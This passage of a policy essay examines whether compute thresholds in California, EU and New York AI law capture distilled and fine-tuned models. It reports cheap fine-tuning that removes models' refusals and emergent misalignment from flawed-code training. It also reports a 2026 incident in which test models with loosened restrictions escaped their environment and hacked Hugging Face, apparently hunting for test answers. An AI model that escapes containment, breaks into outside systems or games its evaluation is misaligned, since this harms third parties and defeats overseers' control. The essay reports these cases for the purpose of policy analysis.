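In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published reports of what they call distillation attacks on their services. Toner describes Anthropic's report as the most detailed. In it, Anthropic attributes over 16 million interactions, through more than 24,000 accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. All three American companies treated the copying as a breach of their terms of service, because the customers were training competing models.

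Anthropic itself decided which interactions were distillation attempts, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. Toner still considers the evidence strong that Chinese companies are using distillation to extract capabilities from American models.

The numbers are large for a breach of contract, but the compute involved is small compared with training. If the 16 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to 32 billion tokens, about 3% of what T generated in the worked example. A model the size of T would need only 6.4×10^22 operations to generate them. Under the EU's rules, the three companies would have to add that amount between them, and it would hardly change any of their totals. A modest amount of copied text adds an enormous number if the law counts the teacher's training, but very little if it counts only the compute used to generate the text.

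Moonshot also made Kimi K2.5, the model on which Cursor built Composer 2. Nobody has publicly established that Moonshot used Anthropic's answers to train Kimi K2.5. If it did, a rule that counted the compute used to train teacher models could attribute Anthropic's training compute to Cursor as well, even though Cursor would have had no practical way of knowing that Anthropic's answers were used.

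### Counting the teacher's compute

Curl proposed that California count the teacher's compute towards the student's total. The advantage is that two models with the same dangerous abilities would get the same treatment, even if one of them needed little compute of its own because it learned from a bigger model. The student in the worked example would count as a frontier model, with a total of about 2.1×10^26 operations. To impose any duties on the student's developer, California would also have to change the condition about the computing "the person has used", as Curl's broader compromise would.

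Taken literally, the proposal would cover far too many models. A model that learned from one paragraph of T's writing would be assigned the same 2×10^26 operations as one that learned from a trillion tokens. Academic researchers often distil commercial models, a practice that Toner says developers mostly accept as legitimate, and almost any new model trained on web text has learned something from older models. A workable rule would need a minimum amount of teaching, a test of the student's abilities or both.

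It would also need a way of handling several teachers. If a student learned from three models the size of T, adding up their compute gives 6×10^26, although the second and third may have added little to what the student learned from the first. If T had itself learned from earlier models, their training would count too, as would the training of their own teachers, and so on. Counting only the largest teacher would avoid most of these problems but would be fairly arbitrary.

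Someone would then have to identify the teacher models, which the student model's weights don't list. The teacher's developer may have records of the conversations, but Anthropic reported that they were spread across thousands of accounts, with an average of fewer than 700 interactions each. The student's developer knows which models it used but has a strong reason not to disclose them if it broke a contract. The Commission has conceded that text from the open web may be impossible to trace. A disclosure duty would therefore probably work for companies that bought their data openly, but not for the companies that prompted the proposal.

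New York's clause met some of these objections, because it required no adding up, excluded cheap experiments and depended partly on a model's abilities. Its opponents still thought it went too far. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, told legislators that obligations on those who "build AI derived from frontier models" could make leading developers hold back releases, and that startups could then lose access to open models. On a campaign page, the group added that the developer of an open-source teacher would have to assess all the risks of any smaller model distilled from it, which it called impossible. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, replied that the bill had no provisions about responsibility for "derivative models".

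Neither side described the text quite accurately. A large developer's protocol had to describe tests of whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. An expensive enough student was itself a frontier model, so T's developer would have had to consider distillation in advance. But it would have had to test T, not every student, and most students would have cost too little to count as frontier models. If a student later caused a disaster, T's developer would have been responsible only if its conduct had been a substantial factor, the other company's actions had been reasonably foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented the harm.

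The $100 million test in New York's clause would have exempted nearly every newcomer, which is almost the opposite of what the clause's opponents feared. A revised clause could keep the $5 million floor and apply to any company that distilled a frontier model into one with similar abilities. It would still need to define "similar", perhaps as scoring within a set margin of the frontier model on named tests.

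Regulators could also ignore the teacher and look only at what the student can do. LawAI, a legal research group commenting on the draft of California's frontier policy report, gave distillation as one reason why models below a compute threshold might later need to be covered, and argued for building in ways to update the rules. In the EU, the Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It could do this for the student without knowing that the teacher existed. However, the Commission would have to wait for evidence of what the student could do, and the provider's systemic-risk duties would begin only when the provider learned of the decision. If the student's weights were already public by then, neither the provider nor the Commission could recall other people's copies.

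## Whether the compute spent on a modification shows how far the model has changed

The EU's one-third rule uses the size of a training run as a sign of how much a company has changed a model. California's cumulative count adds the modifier's operations to the original developer's, which makes sense only if an operation used for reinforcement learning is about as informative to regulators as one used for pre-training. Training a model for longer in the same way usually does change it more, but the effect per operation varies so much between kinds of training that the compute spent on a modification is a poor guide to its importance.

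### How much later training adds

The share of compute that developers use after pre-training now varies widely. In a *Nature* article of September 2025, DeepSeek reported that the later training behind R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with about 2.8 million for the base model. That is roughly 5%, well below the 20% that Erben and colleagues had estimated. The share measured in operations was probably lower still, because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train on it. For its V3.2 model of December 2025, DeepSeek put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. xAI announced in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. Cursor's share of the compute behind Composer 2.5 was 85%, although that included continued pre-training.

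Performance gains aren't proportional to these shares. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training its base model with reinforcement learning alone. This took about 101,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the pre-training total, and raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. This kind of training produced the reasoning ability that made DeepSeek famous, but if another company had done the same to DeepSeek's base model, the compute it used would have been far below the EU's one-third threshold.

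Anthropic's chief science officer has published figures that help separate the two stages. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares models' scores on a capability index with their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
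| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had clearly better pre-training than the other three but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

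Compute can still matter in later training. When OpenAI released o3, it said it had increased the compute for reinforcement learning by another order of magnitude, and that this still improved performance. But the index rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 and by only 6.5 from o1 to o3, so the much larger run seems to have produced the smaller gain. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI changed other things between these models and a point may be harder to gain at the top of the index.

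A more controlled study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025), found a similar pattern. It used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare ways of doing reinforcement learning. As compute increased, performance followed an S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off, at higher scores for some methods than others, however long the run. Two modifiers that use the same compute can therefore end up with quite different models, and a modifier near the top of its curve could double its compute and hardly change the model.

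### Small training runs with large effects

Very small training runs can greatly improve a particular skill. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) reports fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions written by one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 1.2×10^19 operations at 50% utilisation. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, partly because the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering.

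*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews a range of such improvements and expresses each as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect on the relevant test. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase and some to more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A fivefold gain would make model A perform, on the task tested, like a model trained with 3×10^26 operations.

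Pre-training had most likely already given these models most of the knowledge they needed, and the extra training taught them to use it. That would also explain why distillation works so well on students that are already capable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that knowledge left out of pre-training is harder to add later. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's pre-training data, and found that further training on hundreds of millions of tokens of such text didn't fully restore the missing knowledge. So compute may be a better guide to how far a model has changed when a modifier teaches it something new than when the modifier brings out what it has already partly learned.

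Safeguards cost even less to change. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than a dollar made it answer many harmful requests it had previously refused. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. Lermen and colleagues (2023) spent under $200 fine-tuning the largest Llama 2 chat model and reduced its refusal rate to about 1% on their tests, while its general abilities stayed much the same.

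SB 1047's main threshold implies a rate of 10^18 operations per dollar, at which $200 buys 2×10^20 operations. Training that Llama model took about 8.4×10^23, so the change used around 0.02% as much compute as the original training. The everyday fine-tuning in case 1 uses almost the same percentage of model A's training compute.

Some modifiers change a model's behaviour unintentionally. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of flawed code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to programming. A company that made a similar mistake could honestly describe its modification as tiny.

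| Modification | Added compute as a share of the base | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 worked solutions, Qwen 32B | about 0.0004% | AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 56.7% |
| Safeguards removed, Llama 2 70B | about 0.02% | refusals fell to about 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, DeepSeek R1-Zero | about 4%, in chip-hours | AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% |

The safeguard studies used models that are old by late-2026 standards, and developers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove. The AIME results cover a narrow skill. Even so, all three changes matter, and each used far less than a third of the original compute.

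This evidence supports California's sum more than it supports the EU's fraction. If training that uses little compute mostly brings out what a base model has already learned, then the base model's compute is a better guide to the modified version's capabilities than the modifier's compute. A copy of model T fine-tuned with 10^22 operations is still roughly as capable as T, and SB 53 counts it as a frontier model. But SB 53's sum doesn't show whether the copy still has T's safeguards, and on the stronger reading of the law, the company that removed them has no duties.

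### Strong models trained with less than 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train the company's models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations, and some took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this would help competitors, but thought the issue had become too important to keep secret.

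McCandlish didn't explain how Anthropic counted compute. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether Anthropic also counted the compute used when one Claude model generated text to train another, which could matter for a model close to the threshold. McCandlish also didn't name the models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same page, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above 10^26 and that several of its Opus models are below.

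If McCandlish's figures follow SB 53's method, most of Anthropic's 2026 releases weren't frontier models under California law. Anthropic could have released them without the transparency report that SB 53 requires for a new frontier model, though it publishes system cards anyway. SB 53 wouldn't have covered a company that fine-tuned one of those models, on either reading of the developer definition, unless the company's own training took the total compute past 10^26 operations.

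McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, and expected AI's growing role in research to speed up such gains even without much larger training runs. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a note for METR, found from OpenAI's data that the loss of the company's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger runs could cause a faster fall, as could better methods, but *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher's view that efficiency, rather than the absolute amount of compute, accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

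Better methods affect the two kinds of threshold differently. Suppose they let a developer reach a given level of ability with a third of the compute. A developer could then match model T with about 6.7×10^25 operations instead of 2×10^26, and the new model wouldn't be a frontier model in California. In the EU, a modifier of T using the new methods could do as much effective training as T's developer had done without exceeding the one-third threshold. This problem gets worse as the base model ages.

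The disclosure also makes projections of how many models will exceed 10^26 look less reliable. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027, and argues that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover hundreds. These projections may be too high if other leading developers have become as efficient as Anthropic. The threshold would then cover fewer models than the Center expects, but it would also miss more of the models that matter.

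### The Hugging Face intrusion and California's November report

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into parts of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced or disabled the models' ordinary safety restrictions for a cybersecurity test, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The models were apparently looking for the answers to the test. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

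The intrusion didn't trigger SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's explanation that the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. McCandlish instead blamed reliance on the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The state's explanation is more convincing, because SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and breaking into a company's computers normally causes neither. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 therefore wouldn't by itself have made the intrusion reportable. OpenAI hasn't published the compute behind the two models, so nobody outside the company can check whether they were above 10^26 operations.

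The incident does illustrate why compute is a weak measure of change. A model with its restrictions switched off can have the same training compute as the version customers use, and sometimes the same weights.

OpenAI responded by asking California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants to define these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would fix the gap the state identified, but it wouldn't cover anyone who removed the safeguards from someone else's model unless they were already a frontier developer.

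Governor Newsom then convened a group of experts to recommend updates to the state's AI safety laws. The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the state's Government Operations Agency released on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It announces recommendations for:

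- baseline standards set by the state, which all AI companies would have to follow;
- independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment;
- wider reporting of incidents, and a power to order a shutdown in an emergency;
- a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

As the governor's office describes them, none of these recommendations depends on a compute threshold. If the baseline standards apply to all AI companies, a company that modifies a model would have to meet them however little compute it used. Coverage would then depend on what counts as an "AI company". Cursor is obviously one, but Airbnb, which fine-tunes Qwen for customer service, might not be. If Airbnb were covered, the state would face the same complaint about burdening ordinary businesses that it faced over SB 53. The recommendations would also bind no one without legislation.

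### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for using compute is that it can help regulators choose which models to examine more closely, even if it doesn't measure risk accurately. In a 2024 paper on training compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use compute as an initial filter and base the main decisions on other evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended combining compute with other measures.

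Compute suits this role because it is simple to estimate before training starts and fairly hard to game. A developer that wants a lower figure must either lie, which its records could reveal to an investigator, or skip training that would have improved its model. A test score is easier to manipulate because a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test.

These advantages are weaker for modifiers, which often don't know the base model's compute. A modifier can also easily reduce its own compute figure by training on another model's answers or starting from a version that an unrelated company has already improved.

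It is also worse for a filter to miss a dangerous model, which then gets no closer look, than to flag a harmless one, which only wastes some of the developer's time. The studies of low-compute fine-tuning are all examples of dangerous models that a compute filter would miss, which is a good reason not to use the size of a modification as the only filter for modifiers. Compute works better for choosing which base models need attention. Their developers can then assess in advance what low-compute modifications might do, as the EU's guidelines already suggest for models with systemic risk.

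### A threshold of 10^25 operations

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures. Anthropic can't verify its competitors' efficiency, but the proposal seems to go against its short-term interest.

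The table shows which companies would become frontier developers because of each model if California changed only the number. It again assumes that the companies have trained no other frontier models.

| Case | 10^26, own-compute reading | 10^25, own-compute reading | 10^25, inherited-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: another company fine-tunes A with 10^22 | nobody | A's developer | A's developer and the modifier |
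| 2: another company adds 5×10^25 to A | nobody | A's developer and the newcomer | A's developer and the newcomer |
| 3: A's own developer adds 5×10^25 | A's developer | A's developer | A's developer |
| 4: Ash, Birch and Cedar add 1.5×10^25 each | nobody | A's developer and all three | A's developer and all three |
| Another company fine-tunes T with 10^22 | T's developer | T's developer | T's developer and the modifier |

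On the own-compute reading, the lower threshold would solve the two worst cases, because the newcomer in case 2 and each company in the chain used more than 10^25 operations themselves. Cursor, which used about 1.8×10^25 on Composer 2, would also have been a frontier developer. Companies that only fine-tune lightly would stay outside the law, which is good for Airbnb, but removing a model's safeguards would still create no duties.

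On the inherited-compute reading, the lower threshold would make Curl's Airbnb problem much worse. Any company that lightly fine-tuned a base model above 10^25 would be a frontier developer, and many more models exceed 10^25 than 10^26. If the Legislature lowers the number, it should say explicitly whose compute counts.

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, objects that a 10^25 threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 operations, 100 times the threshold. His objection is much weaker if the threshold applies only to large developers, as Anthropic proposes. Four days after Sacks spoke, McCandlish's disclosure showed that some leading models are at less than a tenth of Sacks's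 figure.

A better objection is that 10^25 would cover models that are no longer near the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took about 4×10^25 operations to train, and a revenue test wouldn't exclude it because Meta is a very large company. If efficiency keeps improving, the threshold will need to fall again, and each reduction will bring in more old models.

### Rules based on the company

Another approach is to choose which companies to regulate and then cover all their important models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and suggested spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. A regulator then doesn't have to decide when one model ends and another begins, or whether a distilled student counts, and can also cover models that a company uses only internally.

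Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a new California bill that Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker have introduced. The bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI laboratories can devote to AI that improves itself, and would require independent checks on monthly safety reports. It would restrict the use of compute but would not use compute to determine which laboratories are covered.

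Whether the law covers a modifier depends almost entirely on who the modifier is. If one of the five laboratories fine-tuned T with 10^22 operations, it would already be under the law's supervision, but a start-up that did the same would not be, even if its version was more dangerous. The newcomer in case 2 and the three companies in case 4 would be covered only if they were among the five. A spending test would include somewhat more companies, but it would still miss anyone who made a cheap and harmful change to an open-weight model. Covering only certain companies is reasonable for a law about self-improving AI, which needs enormous resources, but it is less suitable as the only rule for models whose weights anyone can download.

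### Tests of ability

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace fixed compute thresholds with a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop the definition with companies and update it regularly. This would address the main weakness of compute thresholds, because the law would treat two equally dangerous models the same however much compute each took to make.

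The simplest version of the law, covering every model that passed a certain test, would be hard on modifiers because it would cover nearly every fine-tuned copy of T, since nearly all of them would keep T's abilities. It would cover Airbnb again for a change that made the model better at handling refunds. The law could instead compare the modified model with its base on the same tests and cover only modifiers that had raised the dangerous abilities by some set amount. This resembles the EU's legal test of significant change, but with a numerical threshold.

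A comparison of abilities would still miss the removal of safeguards, because the Llama 2 model that stopped refusing was about as capable as before. Regulators would need a second test of how often each version refuses dangerous requests. Even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the test would have to allow for some decline, or a great many businesses would fail it.

Testing also costs money and takes time. A large laboratory already tests its models for dangerous abilities, but a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars may have no staff who can. The results also depend on the testers' skill, since a quick test may miss an ability that appears after the model is trained a little more. Base developers could reduce the burden by publishing a standard set of tests with their own results, so that each modifier would only have to rerun them. For the most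 sensitive tests, such as those about biological weapons, a government body might have to keep the questions secret and run the tests itself.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested pre-training loss as a basis for voluntary limits. It measures the quality of pre-training more directly than compute does, but it would be a poor test for modifiers because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The newcomer in case 2 would have the same figure as model A's developer. Kaplan also warns that a limit based on pre-training loss would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

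### The Department of Technology's recommendations

The California Department of Technology must weigh these options in a report to the Legislature due by 1 January 2027, and then every year. The definitions under review are those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider the definitions used by other governments and in international standards, as well as recommendations from academics, companies and the open-source community. If a federal law adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

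It must also consider three practical matters, which favour different options:

- **Early determination.** With a compute threshold, a company usually knows before training whether it will be covered. A test based on last year's revenue or spending does even better. An ability test does badly, except where a company can predict the result from the base model's scores.
- **Simplicity.** Naming five companies is simplest for everyone else, provided the state has a clear way of choosing them. Counting only a modifier's own compute is simpler than adding up a whole chain.
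- **Outside verification.** Revenue is often public. Anyone can rerun a published test on an open-weight model. Training compute is much harder to check.

McCandlish's disclosure illustrates that last difficulty. Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 operations, and lowered his estimate after the announcement. If those models are below 10^26, a careful outsider was wrong by a factor of at least three, enough to put the models on the wrong side of the threshold. Independent auditors could help. California recently passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. But auditors can check a compute figure only if the developer gives them access to its records.

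The disclosure is also relevant to the department's main task under SB 53, which is to aim for a definition of "frontier model" that covers models at the frontier of AI development. If some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, the present definition doesn't cover them. This is probably the strongest argument for a lower threshold or an additional test. The department could fix the gap without making every modifier a frontier developer, because SB 53 sets a separate aim for the definition of "frontier developer."

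The department accepted public input through its form until 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion and six months before McCandlish's announcement. The department can still consider both events, because it must assess recent evidence and developments, but companies could not use the form to respond to them.

The report doesn't appear to be out yet. California's register of agency reports showed no filing as of August 2026, and there has been no public sign of one since.
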